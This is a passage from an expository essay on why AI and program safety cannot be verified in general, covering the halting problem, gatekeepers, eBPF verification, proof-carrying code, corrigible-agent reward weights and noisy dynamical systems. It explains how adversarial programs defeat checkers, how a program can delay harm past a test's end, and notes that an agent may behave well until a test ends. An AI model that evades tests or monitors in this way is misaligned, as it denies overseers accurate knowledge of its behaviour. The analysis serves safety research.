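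One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports this reply. To show how hard such questions are, they cited a few dozen Turing machines with only five states that people believed would never halt, though no one had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that settles the question for every five-state machine. No general procedure can decide whether a program halts, so the volunteers used a variety of methods, including separate arguments for a few of the hardest machines.

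CSER also rejects the bridging assumption, because engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. It concedes that complex AI programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### One program that can run any other

If a program can run all other programs, no procedure can tell for every input whether it will halt, even though the program itself is fixed. The interpreter for the Python language is one such program. Engineers can study its text for as long as they like, but its input can be any Python program. A procedure that could tell for every input whether the interpreter would halt would therefore solve the halting problem for Python programs, and so for all programs. Engineers can still prove a particular statement about the interpreter, such as that it never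 writes outside a certain folder, if its builders include a check that makes this true.

A similar limit applies to AI agents. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe an agent as a fixed language model connected to a general-purpose computer. The model requests a program, the computer runs it, and the output is added to the text that the model reads before its next request. They construct one such agent, which they call a relay. Given an input x, the relay has the computer run a harmless tool on x, and if the tool ever finishes, the relay requests a dangerous program. If the tool is an interpreter, the relay is unsafe on exactly those inputs where the interpreter halts. Although the relay never changes, no algorithm can decide which inputs are unsafe, and no procedure can list all the safe ones.

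Restricting an agent to a list of approved tools doesn't solve this problem if one of the tools is an interpreter. The agent can pass a dangerous program to the interpreter as data, and every request it makes will be for an approved tool.

So developers can still follow CSER's suggestion, but those who let their agents write and run code have chosen not to. Their agents don't necessarily behave like the relay, which exists only to make the proof work. Franco and Gershenson accept that someone might prove a particular agent safe, but they show that any certification method that never approves an unsafe agent will also fail to approve some safe ones. They also compare a chatbot that talks a person into a crime to a relay passing a dangerous program to an interpreter, and say the chatbot case is impossible to verify too. That is only an analogy, because an interpreter runs whatever it receives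 and people often refuse.

### Finding a violation and certifying its absence

In the halting problem, waiting can confirm that a program halts but not that it will run for ever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, worked out what this means for a gatekeeper who decides which of an AI assistant's programs may run. A procedure *confirms* a group of programs if it eventually accepts every program in the group and never accepts one outside it, though it may run for ever on those outside. Pérez-Acle examined three requirements.

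| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm all violations? | Can a procedure confirm all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: the program never performs a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: what the program publishes is the same whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Response: the program eventually answers every request | No | No |

A gatekeeper can run a program, and if the program ever opens the safe, the gatekeeper knows it is unsafe. But suppose a program runs another program, T, and opens the safe when T halts. It is safe only if T never halts, and no procedure can confirm that for every T. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from Alfonseca and colleagues.

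A gatekeeper can't confirm every leak, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose the secret is either 0 or 1, and an observer sees what the program publishes but not when. If the secret is 0, the program publishes a 0 straight away. If the secret is 1, it first runs T, and publishes a 0 only when T finishes. If T halts, the observer sees a 0 in both cases and learns nothing. If T never halts, the observer sees a 0 only when the secret is 0, so the program leaks the secret. To confirm that leak, the gatekeeper would have to confirm that T never halts. Many other leaks are easy to confirm, such as when a program publishes the secret itself.

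For a similar reason, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will always respond. If a program runs T before it answers any customer, a customer who is still waiting can't tell whether T is slow or will never finish. Even if the program has answered a thousand customers, it may not answer the next.

Pérez-Acle also gives an example of a short, readable program that nobody can currently certify. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not such a sum. Proving that it never opens the safe would therefore prove the conjecture, which has no exceptions below 4 × 10¹⁸ but was still open in November 2026.

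A close variant of this program can now be proved never to open the safe. It opens the safe only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The number 10 passes as 2 + 8, because 2 has one prime factor and 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, has three. Until 2026, mathematicians could prove that all sufficiently large even numbers pass only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports that the AI model GPT-6 Astra then proved it for every even number above 2 without that assumption, and that the proof checker Lean accepted the proof.

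Any set of rules for certifying programs as safe will miss some safe programs, provided that a machine can check each certificate and the rules never certify an unsafe program. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and takes a harmful action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and cause harm, so the rules would have certified an unsafe program. There is therefore no certificate, and the program searches forever without doing harm. The program is only slightly longer than the rules. This argument proves that the program is safe to anyone who trusts the rules, so a larger set of rules could include it, but the larger set would miss another program.

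Pérez-Acle therefore advises phrasing requirements as things a program visibly does. For example, a gatekeeper can confirm that a program publishes a signed statement before it acts, because nothing that happens later can undo the publication.

### Better guessing

AI models have become very good at finding both proofs and security holes, so it is natural to hope that a clever enough model could get past these limits. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, prove that it can't. (In logicians' notation, a Π₁ statement is that every case passes a finite check, and a Σ₁ statement is that at least one case does.)

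A guesser proposes candidates, and a checker tests each of them in finite time. To attack a program, the guesser proposes inputs, and the checker runs the program on each for a set number of steps and looks for a violation. After some number of failures, the pair stops and outputs "no violation". The guesser can be any program that always produces a candidate, including a neural network trained on every exploit ever written.

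A "yes" from this pair is always right, because the checker has detected the violation. But if the question is undecidable, the "no" is wrong for infinitely many programs. If it were wrong for only twelve, someone could add a list of those twelve with the correct answers, and the patched procedure would be right about every program, which is impossible for an undecidable question. The same argument rules out any other finite number.

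A better guesser still finds more violations in the time available, which can matter a great deal in practice. But it helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one violation, as in the break-in of July 2026, and can be sure of it, whereas a defender wants to rely on a search that finds none. In mathematics people mostly want to find a proof, so a failed search loses them little more than computing time.

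A defender can instead try to prove that a particular program is safe, and Kang and Kim stress that undecidability doesn't rule this out. Such a proof usually depends on an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that no step of the program can break. For a lift, it might be that the doors are shut or the lift is level with a floor. If this holds when the lift is switched on, and no instruction can break it, then the doors never open between floors, however many journeys the lift makes.

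Even then, the proof checker may have faults, the mathematical theory may be inconsistent, the specification may leave out something people meant, or the real machine may differ from the one in the proof. Kang and Kim describe a recent example in which AI testing found three faults in the Lean proof checker. An OpenAI agent turned one of them into two separate ways of proving a falsehood. Lean's developers fixed all three faults.

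### Systems that rewrite or supervise each other

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that change their own code. An update rule turns the text of each program into the text of its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if the rule meets three conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether its safety status, safe or unsafe, stays the same after the update. First, programs that compute the same thing must have successors that compute the same thing. Second, a program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe and have an unsafe successor. Third, at least one safe program must have an unsafe successor. Whether a program keeps its safety status then depends only on what it computes, and some programs keep theirs while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies.

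The theorem does not establish Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that people can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. A shop could retrain the fruit-bill network every night, and no bill would exceed 100 coins as long as the shop kept the line of code that caps bills. The theorem concerns update rules that make some safe program unsafe, and engineers can look for a rule that never does. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such a rule sacrifices generality. But if a general system is defined as one that may rewrite itself without restriction, the conclusion follows largely from that definition.

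A second theorem concerns chains of AIs in which each one supervises the one below it. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that every supervisor can run any program and rewrites itself under an update rule that meets the conditions above. Whether each supervisor will stay reliable is then undecidable too, so the supervisor at the top is always uncertified, however long the chain is.

The claim that a useful supervisor must be like this is an inference, based on the argument that a weaker supervisor, which inspects only a fixed set of inputs, can miss a change in behaviour on some other input. That is a fair criticism of testing a system before use. A supervisor that stands between the AI and the world is in a different position, because every action has to pass through it and nothing forces its owners to let it rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita also says the results don't imply that self-modifying systems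 are unsafe.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that no method can give people full control of advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he first argues that computer scientists should make sure a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown that controlling AI is possible even in principle. But he also found no rigorous proof that it is impossible, so this argument leaves the question open.

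Yampolskiy then concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who can control such a system can control anything easier. But the easier cases may have a solution even if the hardest one has none. Yampolskiy agrees, for example, that people can verify and fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

Yampolskiy illustrates what control could mean with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might brake immediately in the middle of the motorway, pull over at the first safe place, or guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive on to a rest stop. It might also ignore the order and stop at a gym because it thinks exercise would be good for the passenger. As the car relies more on its own judgement, the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that neither keeping people in charge nor putting the AI in charge provides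 both control and safety, because people also give foolish and malicious orders, and they give up control if the AI decides for them.

This trade-off is real, but no theorem establishes it. The car that pulls over at the first safe place seems to offer much of both. Yampolskiy would answer that this isn't enough when human extinction is possible, and that the best available is "Safer AI", never completely safe AI. Hardly any machine is completely safe, so someone who demands complete safety can reach that conclusion without computability theory.

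Yampolskiy quotes a good objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes mathematically proving that something is impossible from being unable to see a way to do it. Yampolskiy aims for a mathematical proof. The theorems do prove that no procedure can check every program, but most of the wider case that safe AI is impossible rests on not seeing a way to build it.

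### Probability and stopping

These theorems don't give a probability of harm. They show that any checker must fail on some programs, but those could be programs that nobody would ever write. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that they haven't hit one of the bad cases. They doubt that this confidence carries over to a superintelligence, partly because learning systems adapt, but they admit that computability theory can't settle the question. Pérez-Acle also presents the theorems as worst-case statements and found that random programs seldom run into this limit. However, a capable agent trying to get past a checker is not a random program, and the proofs show how to write programs that a given checker gets wrong.

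The theorems also don't prevent an operator from cutting the power to a program at any moment, without knowing whether it would have finished. Similarly, a monitor can block any call to HarmHumans(), which makes HaltHarm harmless for every T without anyone having to predict whether the call will come. Pérez-Acle counts such monitors among the mechanisms that the results don't rule out, because they change what happens when the program runs instead of judging it beforehand.

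A monitor has to cover every route to the outside, as Kang and Kim point out, and the one in July did not. A monitor also has to recognise harm. This is easy in the proof, where only a routine called HarmHumans() does harm, but a real agent makes calls to send an email or run a script, which can be harmful or harmless.

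## Proofs about restricted programs and limited running time

No procedure can check every program, but engineers can make proofs possible by building only the kinds of programs they know how to check, or by stopping every program after a fixed time. Either the system is then less capable, or the check takes longer than anyone can wait.

### Components that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build in guarantees from the start instead of trying to align an AI after building it. They begin with a finite set of components and operations proved to have the desired property. If combining the components always preserves that property, all of the infinitely many systems built from them have it too.

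Halting is easy to preserve when components are combined. Each layer of an ordinary neural network finishes after a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so a network of 100 layers also finishes. Other properties are harder to preserve. If two components each produce a bill of at most 100 coins, a third component that adds the bills can produce a bill of 200. To keep the total within 100, the builder has to cap the sum or prove that the two bills never add up to more than 100.

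Melo and colleagues assume that people have already written a *judge*, a function that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A developer can then put a filter around any network that halts. If the judge rejects the network's output, the filter replaces it with a stock answer that the judge accepts. The judge therefore accepts every output of the filtered system, whatever the network's weights are. In their example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. It could output 1.3, which is not a valid probability, but a final step can clip it to 1.

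That judge takes one line of code. Melo and colleagues accept that the main practical difficulty is writing a judge for human values, and they leave that to others.

They require halting because a judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. Halting matters less if the only worry is harmful output, because a program with no output has no harmful output. Halting mainly ensures that the user gets an answer.

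The guarantee that a program will stop is also easy to lose. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a token that marks the end of the text. It might never produce that token, so developers set a maximum length. An agent puts the model inside another loop, where it acts, reads the result and acts again. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces this outer loop to end as well. But the judge approves one output at a time, so if it allows payments of up to 100 coins, an agent can empty an account with a thousand approved payments. To prevent this, someone would have to write a judge that checks whole sequences of actions.

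The title of the journal version of Melo, Máximo and colleagues' paper (2025), *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, is true in a narrow sense. If a system always halts and its inputs are L bits long, someone can decide whether it is aligned by running it on all 2ᴸ inputs and showing each output to the judge. The answer may still be that the system is misaligned, as the 2024 version points out.

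### What the machine becomes next

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check of this kind covers only one fixed machine. A system that rewrites itself becomes a different machine, and its owners want a guarantee that also covers its successors. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this requires a proof about every possible finite configuration. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem is an obstacle to such a proof, because it shows that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

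The proof uses the halting problem. If each step of a program's run is written as a row in a table, the complete run fits in a finite table only if the program halts. So the statement "no finite table records a complete run of this program" is true exactly when the program never halts. A procedure that listed all such true statements would eventually identify every program that never halts, which is impossible.

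This objection is strongest against a system that can keep acquiring memory. If the memory is fixed, the system's code is part of what the memory holds, and rewriting the code is one more change of state. A check of everything a machine with a million bits of memory can do would therefore cover all its later versions, but nobody could finish that check. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar point with chess. The game is finite and a correct move always exists, but no computer can go through all of its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions.

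Owners could instead check the system again after each change. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system then has to wait for the result, because otherwise the new version acts before anyone has certified it. Waiting would be a much bigger problem for an agent that is supposed to learn in the middle of a task than for a shop that retrains its fruit-bill network every night, since the shop could keep using yesterday's network until the new one passes, with very little loss.

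### A step limit

If programs may run for only T steps, a gatekeeper can find out whether one opens the safe in that time by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle shows that the same method determines whether a program leaks a secret or answers a given number of requests within the limit. Pérez-Acle also proves that no method that is always right can be much faster on every program.

Suppose programs can run for at most 1,024 steps, and a gatekeeper runs each program for only 512 steps before giving its verdict. A programmer can adapt Contrary, the program from the halting proof, to run the gatekeeper on its own text and do the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "safe", the program opens the safe at step 515. If the verdict is "unsafe", the program stops without opening it. This method fails against a gatekeeper that uses all 1,024 steps, because the program runs out of time before it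 gets the verdict.

Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that used the whole limit was right every time, while the other seven were always wrong, including one that searched the text for the forbidden instruction, one that refused everything and one that flipped a coin.

A higher limit doesn't make the trap much harder to write, because the limit appears in the program only as a number. Going from a thousand steps to a trillion adds nine digits. The theorem allows for a constant factor, since simulating a gatekeeper takes some extra steps. Apart from that factor, an advance check that is always right takes as long on its worst case as running the program in a sandbox that blocks access to the safe. A faster check must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

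Real computers have a limit of this kind even if nobody sets one. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If nothing new comes in from outside, a program that has run for 2ᵐ steps without opening the safe must have returned to an earlier state, and from there it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for any real computer, and people sometimes give this as a reason to ignore the undecidability theorems.

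Limiting a program to m bits of memory doesn't help much in practice, because the number of possible states, 2ᵐ, grows so fast. The 1,024 bits of the Manchester Baby allow about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ states. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them. It also needs at least about m bits of memory, so a small trusted computer can't always be right about every program that might run on a large one.

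Melo and colleagues suggest that designers limit the check to about 2⁸⁰ steps. A computer that checked a billion billion states a second would finish 2⁸⁰ of them in two weeks. But 80 bits of memory, which hold only about ten letters of text, can already be in 2⁸⁰ different states.

### The inputs to a language model

A language model computes each token in a single pass through its layers, which always halts after a number of operations we can calculate in advance. Checking a single pass is difficult because there are so many possible inputs, not because the pass might never halt.

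If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts that are exactly 1,000 tokens long, which is about two pages of English. If the computer that checks a billion billion cases a second had started at the Big Bang, it would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ of them by now. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but a check that skips the gibberish can't guarantee how the model will respond when an attacker types it.

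There are too many prompts to test one at a time, but a proof can cover many inputs at once. For example, one sentence is enough to prove that the line of code capping fruit bills at 100 coins works for infinitely many baskets. For networks, Melo and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into regions, within each of which the network follows a single linear formula, and checking each region as a whole.

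### Random programs

The programs that defeat a fast gatekeeper are artificial, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary short tests fail on random programs. The sample contained 2.2 million programs for a simple simulated machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they opened the safe at some point.

A test that ran each program for 8 steps caught all the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

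Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. A program can delay its violation past the end of any test, but a random program seldom does. However, it is easy to build in a delay deliberately. On the same simulated machine, a program that counts down from 63 before opening the safe opens it at step 129, just after a 128-step test ends.

The random programs had little opportunity to wait like this. An instruction could load a number no larger than 7, and a countdown from 7 opens the safe at step 17. Pérez-Acle also left out of the error counts any program whose behaviour the analysis couldn't determine. This was reasonable, but it excluded exactly the programs that might do something very late.

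Longer tests did not eliminate one kind of error in the confidentiality test. This test compares what a program publishes for the two values of the secret. Some programs publish the same endless sequence for both values, but faster for one than for the other. Whenever the test stops, one record is longer, so the test reports a leak that isn't there. This happened to between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length, in every test of 64 steps or more.

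AI systems differ from these programs in ways that make the result less reassuring. An agent may work for hours before it makes a payment or deletes a file, so its harmful actions can come late without any intention to evade a test. Developers also correct or discard systems that fail their tests instead of picking systems at random, so the unsafe systems they keep are the ones their tests miss. An agent that recognises a test can also behave well until the test ends. Pérez-Acle states that the simulations do not estimate how deployed agents behave.

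### Lists that leave out safe programs

A gatekeeper must admit every required program and no unsafe ones. It can reject safe programs that nobody needs, so it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Pérez-Acle writes this as O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where O is the set of programs the gatekeeper must admit, A is the set it does admit and P is the set of all permitted (safe) programs. If a procedure can decide which programs are in A, the gatekeeper never admits an unsafe program or rejects a required one.

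The simplest safety list admits only programs that don't contain the forbidden instruction. Pérez-Acle tested an equivalent list on every possible machine with three, four or five states. The list never admitted an unsafe machine. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Linux uses a much more refined list. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, can run small programs that users supply, called eBPF programs, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake in one could crash the machine or open it to attackers, so the kernel runs a *verifier* before accepting it. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), the verifier first checks the order in which instructions can run, then works through all the paths the program could take, using symbols in place of actual values. To keep this manageable, it rejects programs with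 unbounded loops. *SafeBPF* (2024) reports that the verifier also rejects programs of more than 4,096 instructions from ordinary users, or more than a million from privileged ones.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records into 800 bytes of space. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and may use the remaining 800 − u bytes, so it can never go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length separately, each as a number between 0 and 800. It adds the two maximums and calculates that the program might write up to byte 1,600.

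Programmers have to work around such rejections. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 code changes that developers made because the verifier rejected a safe program. In 27 of them, the developers broke up or simplified a program that was too large or complex for the verifier. A compiler can also translate correct code into a form that the verifier can't verify. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example in which the rejected code does little more than add one to a number.

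*Proof-carrying code* gets some of these programs accepted by requiring the submitter to supply a proof that the program is safe. The kernel only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. For the 800-byte program, a solver outside the kernel assumes that the second record goes past byte 800 and derives a contradiction, since u + (800 − u) = 800. The formal proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Cai and colleagues report that two projects of this kind have got thousands of previously rejected safe programs accepted.

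This arrangement seems well suited to AI, because an untrusted model can do the hard part, which is finding the proof. But people then have to trust the checker. When Cai and colleagues set out to formalise the kernel's checker, which is about 5,000 lines of code, they found 13 bugs. It accepted some steps without checking them, and some of its algebraic rules were wrong. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted. Their replacement has a Lean-checked proof that it never accepts a false certificate, and it runs 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. It still relies on the eBPF verifier to specify correctly what needs proving. This is a weakness, since *BeePL* (2025) notes that the verifier has accepted unsafe programs as well as rejecting safe ones.

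According to Gumbau Mezquita, an AI subject to this method could no longer take a perfectly safe action if the proof was too long or too hard to find. A proof may also leave out properties that matter. The eBPF verifier, for example, makes sure that a program finishes and stays within its own memory, but a network filter that meets both conditions can still throw away the wrong messages.

### Ranked goals

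*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restricts an agent's goals instead of its code. The aim is to make the agent *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down. An agent that only maximises a reward for its task has a reason to resist shutdown, because it gets no reward once it is off.

Nayebi's agent has five goals, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of its scores on all five. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer to people.

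In the simplest version, the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. It scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 if it doesn't. Truthfulness also scores +1 or −1, and side effects score between −1 and 0. If the task scores between −10 and 10, Nayebi's conditions are met by weights of 43 for deference, 23 for the off switch, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for side effects and 1 for the task. An agent that acts without approval loses 2 × 43 = 86 points. It can't gain anything on the off switch, since waiting already gets the best score there. The most it could gain elsewhere is 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for side effects and 20 for the task, a total of 85, so it always waits.

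Waiting for a person's approval does not guarantee a good result. In Nayebi's example, a person approves everything, including harmful actions, so the agent does harm even though it is perfectly corrigible.

A real agent would have to learn these scores from data, and Nayebi proves that small errors lead to only a small probability of failure. With the weights above, the bound is about 2.33 × (c + 4e), where e is the error in the agent's estimate of its total score and c is how far its choices fall short of the best possible. If both are 0.01, the probability of a safety failure is at most about 12%. The abstract describes the goals as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the estimate to be within e of the true score in every possible situation. Training doesn't guarantee this. For example, the fruit network was exactly right on every basket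 it had trained on but off by one coin on two apples.

The proof for agents that act over many steps also requires the agent to discount future rewards steeply. Nayebi calculates that suitable weights exist if a reward one step later counts for less than about a third as much as a reward now, and proposes clipping the rewards otherwise. The limit seems to be lower, below a tenth, because raising the weight on side effects, as the proof does, also forces up the three weights above it, and these increase the future rewards that the agent has to resist. An agent that discounts the future so steeply would be of little use for a task that takes hours.

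Nayebi also considers attackers who overwrite the agent's goals, after which no assumption about those goals is guaranteed to hold. An attacker could turn the agent into a version of HaltHarm, the program from the containment proof, so no procedure can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever misbehave.

Nayebi responds by asking only about the first H steps, which creates a "decidable island", in the paper's terms. An agent counts as safe if the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The proposed test runs the agent many times in simulation, adds noise to protect private data, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated probability of a violation is below a quarter.

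That test doesn't match the definition. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten is unsafe, but it would usually pass. The test works if every agent misbehaves either always or never, as a program without randomness does in a fixed environment. But if an agent misbehaves once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. Checking every possible sequence of random choices would give an exact answer, but 100 coin flips already have 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes. The island is decidable, as Nayebi says, but the proof doesn't show that anyone can search it quickly.

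Nayebi suggests a horizon H of thousands of tokens, the length of current safety tests. An agent that behaves well for H steps and misbehaves on the next one is safe by this definition, so its operators would have to stop it after H steps or test it again from where it left off.

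## Proofs about continuous and noisy systems

A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so questions about its behaviour are decidable in principle, although finding the answer may take impractically long. That argument doesn't cover a machine that computes with voltages or positions, because a continuous quantity has infinitely many possible values even within a small range. Such a machine might escape the limits that Turing and Rice proved, or it might be harder to check than a digital one.

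Mathematicians treat both kinds of machine as *dynamical systems*, which have a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes over time. The halting problem then becomes a question of *reachability*, or whether a system that starts in one state will ever get to another.

### A tape in two numbers

A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. That symbol and the machine's internal state determine which symbol the machine writes, which state it enters next and whether the head moves one cell left or right.

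If the symbols are digits, two numbers between 0 and 1 can hold the whole tape. Suppose the tape reads 1 3 5 2 7 and the head is on the 5. The digits from the head rightwards give y = 0.527, and the digits to its left, nearest first, give x = 0.31. If the machine replaces the 5 with an 8 and moves right, the numbers become x = 0.831 and y = 0.27. In arithmetic, this step is x → (x + 8)/10 and y → 10y − 5. A point in a square can therefore represent the tape, and each instruction squeezes the square in one direction, stretches it in the other and shifts it. The first digit of y determines which instruction applies, and an extra digit can hold the internal state.

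Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, used a binary version of this idea to design a billiard. A particle passes upwards through a flat surface, bounces off mirrors and comes back to the surface from below. The two coordinates of the point where it crosses encode the tape, and pairs of parabolic mirrors do the stretching and squeezing. The particle hits a certain area of the surface exactly when the Turing machine halts. If the mirrors copy a universal Turing machine, no procedure can decide, for every starting point, whether the particle in that one fixed apparatus will ever hit the area, just as no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the Python interpreter will ever finish running it.

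This is different from chaos, in which small errors in measuring the starting point grow until the forecast is useless. Moore's example of ordinary chaos shifts the digits of the starting point by one place at each step, so predicting the first digit 100 steps ahead requires knowing roughly the hundredth digit at the start. A forecaster who has that digit can read off the answer. With the billiard, even a forecaster who knows the starting point exactly may have to follow the particle to see whether it hits the area, and a million bounces without a hit don't rule out a later one.

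A differential equation can also carry out a calculation step by step. Bournez and Campagnolo (2009), in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, describe how to do this with two smoothly changing variables. During the first half of each second, one variable holds the current value while the other moves towards the next one, and they swap roles during the second half. A variable only has to get within a quarter of the right whole number, because the equation contains a function that rounds it to that number. Reachability is undecidable even for differential equations built entirely from polynomials.

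In theory, a continuous machine can also compute more than a digital one. If t is the time a computation takes, the substitution t = tan(πu/2) fits infinite time into the interval from u = 0 to u = 1. A machine that ran on this schedule could determine within one unit of time whether a program ever halts, but its parts would have to move faster and faster without limit. Bournez and Campagnolo point out that all such results depend on infinite time, space, precision or energy, and they believe that realistic continuous machines can compute only what digital ones can.

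### What noise does to the digits

David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that undecidable physical systems "place major limitations on what we humans can come up with" and that these limitations are inviolable. The theorems do hold, but they assume a particle that follows its path with perfect precision.

In the decimal encoding, the symbol 100 cells from the head changes a coordinate by less than 10⁻⁹⁹. If a disturbance moves the particle by a billionth of the square's width, every symbol beyond about the ninth cell becomes unreliable, and the machine will read the wrong symbols when the head gets there. Bournez and Campagnolo list certain neural networks among the systems that can simulate a Turing machine, but those networks also need numbers of unlimited precision. Real networks store each number in a fixed and usually small number of bits, so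 those numbers can't hold a tape of unlimited length.

Noise can make some questions easier. An example is the *logistic map*, x → rx(1 − x), a simple model of a population that outgrows its food supply. Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, and r, which is at most 4, sets how fast it grows. *Ulam meets Turing* (Rojas and Yampolsky, 2025) proves that for some values of r, almost every starting population leads to the same long-run statistics (the share of time that x spends in each part of its range), but no program can compute them, even though a program can compute r itself to any accuracy.

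Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2018), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, show that this difficulty disappears when a little noise is added. They consider any system whose state stays within a bounded region and follows a computable rule, except that after each step it lands at random within ε of where the rule would put it. For almost every ε, however small, a program can compute the system's long-run statistics to any accuracy. Roughly speaking, noise blurs together states that are closer than ε, so a finite table of the chances of moving between small cells contains nearly all the information that matters. They compare this to weather forecasters, who may be unable to say whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a fairly accurate distribution of temperatures for 1 September next year.

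A noisy system has some computing power, which depends on how many of its states can be reliably told apart. Noise of a millionth of the range leaves about a million distinguishable values, or 20 bits of memory per variable. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) gives evidence for a general principle that the memory a physical system can preserve from one moment to the next limits what it can compute. To get 40 bits from one variable, an engineer would have to reduce the noise to a millionth of a millionth of the range, whereas a digital engineer can add 20 more one-bit cells. Braverman and colleagues note that a digital computer with unlimited storage would be robust against noise and able to simulate any Turing machine, but it would need an unlimited number of variables.

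Analog machines may be able to compute even less if the noise follows a bell curve, because a very large disturbance is then always possible. According to Bournez and Campagnolo, some analog machines with such noise can recognise only patterns that depend on a fixed number of the most recent inputs.

### Whether a state is reachable

Long-run statistics don't settle most safety questions. A reactor operator wants to know whether the reactor will ever overheat, and would not be reassured to learn that it will overheat only 0.01% of the time.

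Suppose a tank is 0.8 full and loses half its water every hour. It will never be 0.9 full, even if a disturbance can raise or lower the level by up to 0.1 each hour, because the level is then at most 0.5 after the first hour and never rises above that again. Without a disturbance, the tank will also never be completely empty, because each hour leaves half the water behind. But even a tiny disturbance could empty it once the level was low enough.

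Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, call a system *robust* if infinitesimal disturbances don't change which states it can reach. The tank isn't robust, because arbitrarily small disturbances can empty it, but it can't become empty without one. They prove for several types of system that reachability is decidable if the system is robust.

The proof combines two searches. The first follows the system from its starting state and stops if it reaches the target. The second divides the possible states into small cells and draws an arrow from each cell to every cell that the system might reach from it in one step, with a margin for error. If no chain of arrows leads from the start to the target, the target is unreachable. If one does, the search is repeated with smaller cells. For a robust system, one of the two searches always finishes, which gives a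 general way to confirm that something will never happen. The halting problem has no such method. However, both searches run forever for the question of whether the tank will ever be empty.

Asarin and Bouajjani stress that noise alone doesn't make reachability decidable. If a state counts as reachable when arbitrarily small disturbances can bring the system there, a procedure can confirm every unreachable state but not every reachable one. Without noise, the reverse is true.

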